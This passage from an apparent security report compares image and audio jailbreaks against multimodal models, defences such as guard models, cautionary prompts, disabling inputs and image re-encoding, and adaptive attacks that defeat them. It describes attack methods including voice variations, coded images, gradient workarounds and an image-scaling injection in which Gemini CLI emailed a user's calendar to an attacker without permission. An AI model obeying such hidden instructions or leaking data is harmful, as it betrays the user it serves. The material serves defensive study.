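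Kumar and colleagues' results are good evidence that refusals can fail badly on a specialised subject even when they work on common ones, though we can't reliably estimate from them how often image attacks succeed in general. A developer who tests image inputs only with common harmful requests could miss the most important failures.

### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with known jailbreaks, some using text alone and some combining text with images. GPT-5.2 gave safe replies to 97.2% of the attacks with images, followed by Qwen3-VL at 78.9%, Gemini 3 Pro at 75.4%, Grok 4.1 Fast at 68.3% and Doubao 1.8 at 58.7%.

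All five models did worse against the text-only attacks. GPT-5.2 gave safe replies to 54.3% of them, and the other four to between 31% and 46%. This weakens the case for restricting image input as a defence against jailbreaks, because an attacker without it could still have used text attacks that often worked. The comparison doesn't show that image input is safer than text, because the two sets contained different attacks.

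Developers report less about image jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with forbidden requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe replies more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. The card describes its jailbreak tests separately, without mentioning images or sound. The image results therefore show how the model handles forbidden requests, but not how well it resists attacks like those in OmniSafeBench-MM.

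### Spoken requests

Feng and colleagues ran the most systematic of these audio tests. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from a public text benchmark, turned them into synthetic speech, and played them to ten open audio-language models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The models received no text version of the requests.

For the voice attack, the researchers prepared 20 recordings of each harmful request with different accents, emotions, ages, genders, speeds and languages. For the signal attack, they processed one recording in 20 ways, for example by adding noise or an echo. An attack counted as successful if any of its 20 recordings worked. They then repeated the tests with two defences: a guard model that analyses the audio of each request and blocks those it classifies as malicious, and the cautionary system prompt mentioned earlier. The table gives averages over the ten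 models.

| Spoken request | No defence | Guard model | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Typical jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request wrapped in a role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Any of 20 signal changes | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Any of 20 voice variations | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
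| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The 45.8% success rate for voice variations partly reflects the number of tries. If every recording had an independent 7.1% chance of success, at least one of 20 would work with probability 1 − (1 − 0.071)²⁰ ≈ 77%. The measured rate was lower, presumably because some requests failed in almost any voice. Varying the voice still mattered because the models in this test always chose the most likely next token, so replaying a recording should have produced the same reply, while changing the voice could produce a different one.

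The voice attack also used recordings in ten languages, and only about one in seven recordings was in English. Some of its successes may therefore reflect weaker refusals in other languages, as in Derner and Batistič's tests, and typed translations might have had similar results.

Role-play, which depends on wording rather than sound, was the strongest attack that used a single recording. It took about 12 seconds per request to prepare and run, compared with 75 seconds for 20 voice variations. Feng and colleagues conclude that role-play is the more practical threat, though 75 seconds would hardly deter someone who wants one particular answer. Turning off audio would stop the voice variations, but an attacker could still type the role-play. The study has no typed versions of its requests, so it can't show how much safer the models would have been with text alone.

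The models varied widely around these averages. Voxtral Small, the most vulnerable, complied with 19% of plain harmful requests and 66% of those with voice variations. Qwen3-Omni complied with no plain requests and only 1% of those with signal changes, but 24% of those with voice variations. MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest rate for voice variations, 12%, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests, so it distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless ones.

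Kumar and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added an echo to spoken requests about weapons, which raised the success rate on GPT-4o's audio version from 25% to 74%. The same requests succeeded 0% of the time when typed, but that test used a different version of GPT-4o, so the comparison is less reliable than the one between plain and echoed speech. Subject matter again seems important. For general harms, most of their altered recordings succeeded less than 10% of the time, which is closer to Feng and colleagues' results.

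### What the guard model and the defensive prompt cost

In Feng and colleagues' tests, the guard model almost eliminated attacks with typical jailbreak wording but barely affected the voice variations, which still succeeded in 44.1% of cases. Translation may be part of the reason, if the guard is worse at recognising malicious requests in languages other than English. The guard also raised the refusal rate for benign requests to 30.7%, so an operator worried about persistent attackers would refuse many harmless requests and gain very little protection.

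The defensive prompt worked better against every attack except the typical jailbreak wording, and cut the success rate of voice variations to 9.8%. It would probably refuse a smaller share of harmless requests in a product that handles everyday questions, because those in the benchmark touch on sensitive subjects by design.

The prompt's effects also varied widely between models. On MiDashengLM, it cut the success rate of voice variations from 60% to 23% while raising benign refusals only from 5% to 14%. On Audio Flamingo 3, it almost eliminated successful attacks, but benign refusals rose from 6% to 53%. On MOSS-Audio-4B, it raised the success rate of voice variations from 12% to 22%. An operator would need to measure attack success and benign refusals on its own model before choosing such a prompt over switching audio off.

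## Switching image or audio input off

An operator can avoid the trade-offs of guard models and cautionary prompts by refusing images or audio altogether. If no image reaches the model, no image attack can work, including those not yet invented. But the operator has to block every route by which images or audio could reach the model, and attackers can still use text.

### Where an operator can block an input

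The most reliable way to block image or audio input is to use a model that can't process it. A text-only model has no encoder or projector to turn pixels or sound into vectors, and no setting can add one. An operator who runs an open multimodal model can get a similar result by deleting those parts, though what to delete depends on the model's design. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, for example, the operator would need to remove the layer that projects raw sound into the language model. With Apertus 1.5, which turns sound into codes, the operator would also need to check that users can't type those codes.

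The server, the program that runs the model and answers requests, can instead reject any request that contains an image or a recording. This protects every application that uses the server, but the protection fails if someone changes the setting or adds a second server without the rule. Accepting only plain text is safer than blocking a list of file types, because the list can miss a format.

An application can also hide its upload button or microphone. This stops ordinary users, but if the server still accepts images, an attacker can send one to it directly.

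Permissions can limit an input to certain users. The quiz assistant from the earlier example might accept photographs from teachers but not from pupils. This works better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection, because a trusted teacher may upload a worksheet in which a stranger has planted an instruction.

Images still enter a model that has been told to ignore them, and they can affect its output. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which raised three commercial models' refusal rates by 23 to 54 percentage points. A system prompt telling the models to disregard the image reduced that increase by only 6 to 12 points.

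### How images and sound still get in

Blocking uploads leaves several other routes open, especially in systems that use tools or combine several models.

| Route | How media arrives | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Software turns each page of a PDF into a picture for the model | Pass on only the document's text, and reject scans |
| Screenshots | A tool that operates a browser or computer returns pictures of the screen | Have the tool return the page's text instead |
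| Other agents | Another AI agent forwards a file or puts an image in its message | Check agents' messages as strictly as users' |
| Links | The server downloads a picture or recording from an address in the request | Turn off downloads, or check each file on arrival |
| Video | One file carries both pictures and a soundtrack | Block video, or strip out the blocked part |
| Saved material | Old conversations and document stores hold images from before the block | Check saved material each time the system loads it |
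| Backup models | A router sends some requests to a second model that accepts images | Apply the block to every model |

An operator who blocks only audio files can easily overlook the soundtracks in videos. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added a spoken wrong answer to the soundtracks of videos and left the pictures unchanged. On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the attacker's answer in 43.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% with the original soundtracks.

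All these routes end at a model's encoder, or at whatever part does the same job. A check just before that point covers them all, while an operator who checks each route separately has to find every one. Even this check misses a system in which a second model describes the image, because the main model then receives only text.

The operator must also decide what happens to a request that includes a blocked file. If the software silently drops the file, the model may answer a question about a picture it never received. Adding a note about the file for the model can also have side effects. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a system message that mentioned an attached file, with no file attached, it refused 40% of the harmless but sensitive questions instead of 14%. A shorter message that only told the model to respond to the text accounted for 10 of those 26 percentage points.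 It is safer to reject the whole request and tell the user why.

### When removing an input helps

Suppose, hypothetically, that the best text attack on a system succeeds for 30% of harmful requests, the best image attack for 50% and the best audio attack for 40%. An attacker who knows these rates and can use any input will choose images, so the system's overall attack success rate is the largest of the three:

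S = max(30%, 50%, 40%) = 50%

Turning off image input lowers the attacker's success rate only from 50% to 40%, because the attacker switches to audio. Turning off audio alone doesn't lower the rate, because the attacker can still use images. Turning off both lowers it to 30%, the success rate of attacks through text.

This calculation assumes that the attacker uses the same input for every request. A persistent attacker might try each request through every available input, and only one attempt has to succeed. If the three attacks succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 79%.

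| Inputs left on | Attacker uses the best input | Attacker tries every input |
|---|---|---|
| Text, images and audio | 50% | 79% |
| Text and audio | 40% | 58% |
| Text and images | 50% | 65% |
| Text only | 30% | 30% |

Under the second assumption, turning off audio does help. Results for real attacks probably fall between the two columns, because when a request fails as text, the model often refuses it in other forms too. Attacks that split a request between text and an image count as image attacks here, since they fail without the image.

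The success rates are also uncertain, which strengthens the case for removing an input that testers have barely examined. Suppose the audio rate in the example is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, which averages to 40%. The attacker would use images in the first case and audio in the second, for an expected success rate of (50% + 60%) / 2 = 55%. Turning off audio would lower the expected rate to 50%, even though audio attacks succeed less often on average than image attacks.

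Prompt injection is different because the attacker often can't choose which type of input to use. Someone who controls only the soundtrack of a video can't type in the user's chat window. Turning off audio input stops this attacker, even if typed attacks succeed more often.

### Whether images or sound are the weakest point

Tests by professional red teamers suggest that switching off image input would do little to protect some models. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), 26 red teamers wrote 726 attack prompts, half using text alone and half using images, with an equivalent text prompt for each image prompt. Human raters judged the replies. On GPT-5, 26.2% of the text attacks and 27.4% of the image attacks succeeded, so removing images would lower attackers' best success rate by about one percentage point. On Qwen Omni, it would lower that rate by about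 two points. On Pixtral Large, text attacks succeeded 60% of the time and image attacks 50%, so removing images would not lower the rate at all.

These prompts were a fixed, hand-written set in English. A more specialised image attack might have shown a larger gap, since the coded images in Jia and colleagues' tests succeeded about half the time on two commercial models.

The weakest input also varies between models when an attacker wants a wrong answer instead of a harmful one. Chen and Ghadiyaram gave models the same false answer in typed text, in speech on a video's soundtrack, or in on-screen writing. The table shows how often each model chose that answer on WorldSense. Without an attack, the models chose it in 10% to 18% of cases.

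| Model | Typed | Spoken | Written on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.8% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6% | 32.2% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.9% | 60.6% | 73.2% |

If an attacker could use typed text, speech or on-screen writing, turning off both image and audio input would lower their best success rate by 13 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3 points on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not at all on the other two models. Turning off only one input would lower the rate on Flash-Lite by less than 2 points, because speech and on-screen writing worked almost equally well. However, the typed attack assumes that the attacker can write in the user's prompt. Turning off both inputs would be far more useful against an attacker who controls only the video.

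For sound, there is a theoretical reason to expect small gains as models improve. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, studied models trained to represent speech and text in similar ways. They prove that the probabilities of an unsafe reply to spoken and typed versions of the same attacks must satisfy

|P_audio − P_text| ≤ √(δ/2)

Here δ is an upper limit on how much the model's internal vectors for the spoken and typed versions differ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If δ is 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Removing audio could then lower the success rate of these attacks by no more than 10 percentage points, because the attacker could type the same words. If δ is 2 or more, the formula puts no limit on the difference.

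In their experiments, text jailbreaks read aloud by a synthetic voice worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. The formula gives less assurance about attacks that depend on the voice or the recording, such as Feng and colleagues' changes of accent and emotion, because these attacks may push the vectors for speech and text further apart.

### The same request with and without an image

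The most direct way to estimate what images add to an attack is to keep the request the same and change only the image. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent each of 313 harmful requests to five models as plain text, as text with an unrelated photograph, and through several published image attacks. The distraction attack in the table hides parts of the request among other pictures. The last column gives the highest rate among the five attack versions they tried. On three models, that rate came from an image containing a coded request.

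| Model | No image | Unrelated photo | Distraction attack | Best image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% | 28.4% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 32% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 60% | 96% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 84% | 84% |

An ordinary photograph made almost no difference, so the attacks worked because of the image's content. A language model judged the replies. Using a second judge changed the rates by up to 18 points, but most of the gaps between the attacks and the plain requests are much larger.

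Removing images would stop all of these attacks, but the success rate could stay above the figures in the "no image" column. Those figures come from plain requests, and an attacker limited to text would use a text jailbreak. Ma and colleagues' text jailbreaks got unsafe replies from GPT-5.2 in nearly half of cases. The code in the strongest images could also be typed, and without results from a typed version, we can't tell how much of that attack's success depended on the image.

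Chen, Dawoud and colleagues found that it is difficult to use simple measurements to block attack images while still accepting photographs. They tested a filter based on how much visual detail each part of an image contained. When set to catch 80% of the parts taken from attack images, it also flagged 67% of the parts taken from harmless photographs.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested a blank image, which contains no information about the request. They sent each model 100 requests of each kind, with and without the image. The sensitive questions, on topics such as privacy or self-harm, were harmless but sounded as though they might not be. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without the image and the second is with it.

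| Model | Neutral requests refused | Sensitive questions refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0% → 1% | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

With the blank image, the first three models refused both harmful and sensitive requests more often. Attack success fell by 5 to 18 points, though the 5-point drop on GPT-4o mini was not statistically significant. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. On Pixtral 12B, an open model from Mistral, harmful requests succeeded far more often with the same image.

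Blocking image input on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives attackers no new option. Harmful requests succeeded more often without the blank image, but attackers could always leave the image out. On Pixtral, the block has a clear benefit because it removes an attack that requires no skill.

Switching image input off could also help honest users. Some applications attach a screenshot to every message, even when the question does not need one. If screenshots affect a model as blank images do, removing them would prevent many needless refusals. This is uncertain because the study used simple images, such as blank canvases and a line drawing, and refusal rates varied with an image's colour, size and content.

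The results also suggest the opposite policy, which is to attach a blank image to every request as a cheap defence. Zhang, Feng and colleagues give a formula for when that would be worthwhile:

k = ((1 − π) / π) × (Δ_benign / Δ_harmful)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, Δ_benign is the rise in refusals of harmless requests, and Δ_harmful is the fall in attack success. The policy is worthwhile only if one harmful reply is worse than k needless refusals. If 1% of the sensitive requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 are harmful, then k = 99 × 51/18 ≈ 280. For most products, preventing one harmful reply does not justify about 280 needless refusals, especially as an attacker may have a stronger attack than a plain request.

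Other open models show the same mixed effects, mostly on a smaller scale. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent typed harmful requests to ten such models with various images. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests whatever the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% without an image but 76.9% with a harmful one, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% without an image and 95.6% with a blank one. An operator can't know whether images make a model more or less cautious without testing it.

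### Whether blocking images restores text-only safety

Blocking images forces an attacker to put the request in text, the form that models refuse most reliably. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 972 typed requests with versions that moved part of the meaning into an image. For harmful requests, the refusal rate was lower with the image by an average of 31.6 percentage points on four open models, by 26.0 points on GPT-5.4 mini and by 22.1 points on Gemini 3 Flash. When asked to compare the two versions, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both judged that they meant the same thing in nearly every case.

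They also found that the open models still had a working refusal mechanism. Each model has a region in its internal vectors that leads to a refusal. Typed harmful requests usually fall inside it, but many of the image versions fall outside. When the researchers moved the vectors for image requests into the region, the models refused even harmless ones. Li and colleagues reached a compatible result by a different method. They found an average of 88 neurons per model that drive refusals of harmful text, but at most nine per model for harmful images. Suppressing the text neurons cut refusals by 9 to 33 points.

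However, visual training may have weakened the refusal mechanism, and blocking images doesn't reverse that training. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models with the vision-language models built from them, using identical text and no images. Llama 2 Chat complied with none of the harmful instructions on one benchmark, while MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, complied with 19%. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate rose from its underlying language model's 3.3% to 6.5% on that benchmark, and from 9.5% to 26.5% on a second set of unsafe questions.

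Harmful material in the visual training data caused part of the weakening. Removing the harmful examples a classifier found lowered LLaVA's rate on the second set only to 22.5%, so the rest of the weakening came from harmful examples the classifier missed or from the training itself. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) reports the same kind of weakening in three other comparisons between vision-language models and the language models they were built on.

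Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered both the text and the images before training. Even so, the average success rate of text attacks on Llama 2 Chat rose from 10.4% to 54.4% after visual training. Attacks with images succeeded 96.2% of the time. Blocking images would help greatly, but text attacks would still succeed about five times as often as on the original model. The text and image figures come from different benchmarks, so the benefit of blocking images is less certain than the increase in successful text attacks.

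The original model also refused 68% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Visual training cut this rate to 19.6%. The training therefore made the model more willing to answer in general, which is an improvement when the request is harmless.

Further safety training can restore a model's refusals of harmful text requests, but the result depends on how the training is done. When Lee and colleagues mixed image-based safety examples into the visual training, attack success fell to 3.1% with images but only to 44.8% with text. Blocking images on that model would leave text, the weaker input, open to attack. When they did the safety training after the visual training, attack success fell to 0.7% for both, but the model refused 73.2% of the harmless questions and its average score on image understanding fell from 64 to 42. The lower image score wouldn't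 matter to an operator who plans to block images anyway, so safety training after visual training suits a text-only product better than a general one.

Training on sound can weaken refusals too. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained three audio-language models further on harmless recordings. In the worst case, the success rate of spoken harmful requests to Kimi-Audio rose from 4.6% to 87.1% after training on the quarter of a dataset whose words most resembled harmful requests. After training on a random quarter, the rate was 5.4%. Training did not change the audio encoder, so the damage must have been in the language model, where it would remain after an operator switched audio off. The tests used spoken requests, so they don't measure how much training weakened refusals of typed ones.

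The strongest evidence on visual training comes from models released in 2023, whose makers often added vision to a finished language model with little further safety training. Li and colleagues tested ten newer models, which refused between 79% and 99.6% of harmful requests without an image. A model with visual training can therefore still refuse most harmful text requests. The study didn't compare these models with their text-only originals, which may not exist for models trained on images from the start, so it can't establish whether visual training made them less safe. If a text-only version exists, an operator who needs no images should test both it and the multimodal model with images blocked, since the two may differ in safety even though they accept the same inputs.

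### What users lose

Blocking an input limits a product more if more of its work requires that input. A recipe assistant without images can still read recipes, but the quiz assistant can no longer mark handwritten work. A model can't read charts or scanned letters without images, or operate software that gives it only a picture of the screen. If audio is off, it can't hear tone of voice, music or a faulty engine.

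Blocking an input can also remove information that a safety tool needs. Chen and Ghadiyaram took harmful videos and added speech that described them as safe, and models' detection of harmful content fell by about 18%. Muting the videos would stop this attack, but a moderation system would then miss threats and abuse that occur only in speech.

Users can sometimes work around a block on images by typing out the text in a picture or describing what it shows. This takes time, introduces mistakes and is impossible for some of the people who benefit most from these inputs. A blind person who wants to know what a medicine label says can't describe the label to the model, and someone who can't use a keyboard may depend on speech.

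## Shrinking and re-encoding images

An operator whose users need pictures can keep image input on and shrink, compress or slightly distort each image before the model receives it. These input transformations take little compute and stop many ready-made attacks, but attackers who plan for them can often defeat them. Careless shrinking can also reveal an instruction that was invisible at full size.

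### What shrinking removes

Shrinking software computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted average of pixels in the large one. If x lists the pixel values of the large image and y those of the small one, then, apart from rounding,

y = Kx

where K is a fixed matrix of weights. Suppose the software halves a row of four pixels by averaging neighbouring pairs. The values 100, 120, 60, 60 become 110 and 60. The values 120, 100, 60, 60 give the same result, so nobody can tell from the small image which of the first two pixels was brighter.

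If an image of N values shrinks to M values, at least N − M independent patterns of change leave the small image unchanged. When the 4,000 by 3,000 photograph from the earlier example shrinks to 912 by 672, about 95% of the independent ways to alter it have no effect on what the model receives. Shrinking also removes most random speckle. If the software averages blocks of 16 pixels, and each pixel's value rises or falls at random by 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, the average typically changes by only 8/√16 = 2 steps.

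An attacker who knows K doesn't have to rely on random changes. Raising all 16 pixels in a block by 8 steps raises the average by the full 8. Working out which blocks to raise is also easy, because the gradient passes straight through a linear map:

∇ₓL = Kᵀ∇ᵧL

Here L is the attacker's loss, as in the earlier formula, and Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The attacker can treat shrinking as one more layer of the model and optimise through it. However, the small image has fewer values for the attacker to control, and the experiments on image classifiers described earlier suggest that this makes an attack somewhat harder.

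### Compression, fewer colours and random changes

Other transformations discard information in a way that leaves the attacker no useful gradient. JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mix of wave patterns and rounds the amount of each, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, describes it as a natural defence because ordinary image software already includes it.

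Reducing the colour depth rounds the pixel values. Cutting each colour value from 8 bits to 3 leaves 8 possible levels instead of 256, about 36 steps apart, so rounding often removes a change of 8 steps. But the same change can push a value near a rounding boundary to the next level. There are seven boundaries, so about 7 × 16 / 256 = 44% of all possible values lie within 8 steps of one, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule can concentrate on those values.

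A defender can also crop, resize or pad each image at random, so that the attacker can't predict exactly what the model will receive.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five such defences on a classifier that labels photographs. Three were JPEG compression, 3-bit colour and random cropping. The fourth kept a random selection of pixels and filled in the rest with the simplest image that fitted them. The fifth, called quilting, rebuilt the image from a library of a million small patches taken from clean photographs.

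The classifier labelled 76% of clean photographs correctly but almost none of the attacked ones. Averaging its answers over 30 random crops raised accuracy on attacked images to between 40% and 60%. Filling in pixels and quilting raised it to between 30% and 40%. The attacker in these tests had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the defence. Guo and colleagues argued that the randomness and the missing gradient would hinder even an attacker who knew about it.

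### How adaptive attacks defeated these defences

That argument failed within months. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced attacks against defences that hide or scramble the gradient.

An attacker can get around a transformation that has no gradient because a useful transformation must leave the picture recognisable, so its output closely resembles its input. The attacker runs the real transformation to see how the model responds, but computes the gradient as though the transformation had changed nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. For random transformations, the attacker averages the gradient over many random versions, which produces an image that fools the model under most of them.

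These attacks reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' defence to 0%, along with that of a defence by Xie and colleagues that resized and padded images at random. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. A classifier trained on attacked images, with no transformation, kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that this defence depended on a hidden gradient. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0% results because the test used a different set of smaller images.

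These attacks require the model's weights, so the operator of an open model should assume that a determined attacker can defeat any fixed or random transformation of this kind. On a closed model, a transformation is another thing that can stop an attack from transferring, but the attacker can still allow for likely transformations when building the image.

### Tests on vision-language models

Recent studies have mostly repeated the easier test, in which the attacker ignores the defence. *UniGuard* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5 with optimised images and typed prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies. An automated scorer counted an attack as successful if the reply was probably toxic, threatening, profane, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity.

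| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Slight blur | 39.0% |
| Heavy compression | 37.7% |
| UniGuard's image noise alone | 38.8% |
| UniGuard's added text alone (best version) | 56.2% |
| UniGuard's noise and text together | 25.2% |

UniGuard is a defence that adds a fixed pattern of noise to every image and a short piece of text to every prompt. Oh and colleagues computed the noise much as an attacker would, but to make harmful replies less likely. Without the added text, the noise did no better than an ordinary blur. Both probably worked mainly by disturbing the attacker's pattern, and UniGuard's advantage came from combining the noise with text. Some of the remaining successful attacks may be due to the typed prompts, which blurring an image can't affect.

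*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) found larger reductions. The researchers made small changes to an image that caused a model to carry out the attacker's task instead of the one the user had typed. They built the images on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tested them on that model and four others. The table shows success rates on everyday photographs.

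| Defence | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2), used to build the attack | MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | BLIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 91% | 96% | 91% |
| Random resizing and padding | 14% | 5% | 18% | 25% | 22% |
| Small random rotation | 23% | 10% | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| JPEG compression | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| Combined answers from masked copies | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

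JPEG compression stopped most of the attacks and did better than random resizing on four of the five models. The most effective defence, SmoothVLM, hides random parts of several copies of the image and combines the model's answers, so it needs several queries per request. Results were weaker on another set of photographs, where 17% to 39% of attacks still worked after random resizing and 17% to 19% after compression.

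Yang and colleagues optimised these images against undefended models, as in Guo and colleagues' tests. The low rates therefore show that the attack often fails against a transformation it wasn't designed for, and an adaptive version might do much better. The models are also old and small. On images containing text, the attack succeeded only about 10% to 21% of the time on the newer Qwen2.5-VL, even without a defence.

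### UniGuard and JailGuard on GPT-4o

Unlike a readable request in an image, optimised noise depends on exact pixel values, which makes it fragile. Jia and colleagues tested defences on GPT-4o against four black-box attacks that need no optimised noise. The defences included UniGuard and JailGuard, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed to detect attacks rather than neutralise them.

JailGuard makes several altered copies of a request. It can flip, rotate, crop, blur or recolour the image, hide part of it, and change the typed text by swapping in synonyms or translating it into another language and back. The model answers every copy, and JailGuard blocks the request if the answers differ too much, on the theory that these changes disrupt attacks more easily than harmless requests. It also blocks the request if every answer is a refusal.

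To compare the answers, JailGuard measures how similar each one is to all the others, and scales each answer's list of similarities to sum to 1. It then calculates the divergence between every pair of lists:

D(i, j) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) × ln(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k))

Here Qᵢ(k) is the scaled similarity between answers i and k. Suppose two of three answers are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to each. The first answer's similarities, (1, 1, 0.5), are scaled to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the third's, (0.5, 0.5, 1), to (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The divergence between the two scaled lists is about 0.19. JailGuard would block the request because this is above the threshold of 0.025 that it used for images on MiniGPT-4.

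| Attack on GPT-4o | No defence | UniGuard | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction (CS-DJ) | 23.0% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Writing in an image (FigStep) | 9.7% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Split request (HIMRD) | 12.9% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Coded request (MML) | 56.6% | 49.5% | 56.1% |

Both defences nearly eliminated the distraction attack, which depends on a busy arrangement of pictures that noise or cropping may disrupt. They had little effect on the coded request, the most successful attack. If the model can still read and decode the message in every altered copy, its answers will agree and JailGuard will not detect the attack.

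UniGuard's results also can't be credited to image changes alone, because it adds text to the prompt. Jia and colleagues tested another defence, AdaShield-S, that only adds a protective prompt. It beat UniGuard on three of the four attacks, cutting FigStep to 1.3%, the split request to 1.4% and the coded request to 37.9%. A written warning was usually more useful than UniGuard's noise against attacks that a model can read. The comparison doesn't report how often models refused harmless requests, so the warning may have caused more of these refusals, as the cautionary prompt did in the audio tests.

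### How shrinking can reveal a hidden instruction

Shrinking an image can also create an attack, because some resizing software ignores most of the original image. A common method computes each pixel of the small image from four pixels of the large one, no matter how much the image shrinks. An attacker who changes only those pixels can control what the small image shows while barely altering the large one. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack.

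*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) illustrates the attack with a 3,744 by 6,660 pixel photograph of a sloth that turns into a shark when software shrinks it to 299 by 299. The software reads at most four of the original's pixels for each of the 89,401 pixels in the small image. That is at most 357,604 of the original's 24.9 million pixels, or about 1.4%.

Averaging every pixel when shrinking an image, instead of sampling a few, forces an attacker to change much more of the image. Suppose a black block of 400 pixels shrinks to a single pixel, and the attacker wants that pixel to have a brightness of 100. If the software samples four pixels, the attacker needs to change only those four, or 1% of the block. If it averages all 400, their values must add up to 40,000, so the attacker must change at least 157 pixels, or 39% of the block, even at the full brightness of 255. A person looking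 at the large image would probably notice, since the eye also blends fine detail.

Lohn tested this by hiding each of 1,000 photographs inside another. With the software's default settings, a classifier identified the visible photograph in 0.2% of cases and the hidden one in 86.6%. With averaging turned on, it identified the visible one in 82.1% of cases and the hidden one in 0.3%. Averaging reduced accuracy on clean photographs only from 86.9% to 85.0%, but it could be far slower on large images. At the time, averaging was off by default in two popular software libraries, TensorFlow and OpenCV.

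*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) showed that the attack worked on commercial AI products. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The software shrank the image, which made a hidden instruction readable, and the assistant emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The user never saw the smaller image, and the assistant didn't ask for permission because its connection to the tool that sent the data approved every action automatically.

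The company reports successful attacks on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on a phone, Google's Vertex AI, and Genspark, another company's assistant. It gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking large images. Developers who must shrink an image should show the user exactly what the model will receive. For a Gemma 4 model with a budget of 280 vectors, the upload limit would be about 645,000 pixels, while a typical phone photograph has 12 million. Users would have to shrink most photographs themselves, which is inconvenient but lets them see the result. A preview does not help when an agent collects images from websites with nobody watching. The company therefore considers it more important to set general limits on what an agent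 may do, and says that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

It also warns against relying on whichever resizing method seems safest. Some methods read more pixels but give some of them much more weight, and software libraries implement the same method differently. Lohn's results support averaging as a precaution, but they cover only one simple way of hiding an image.

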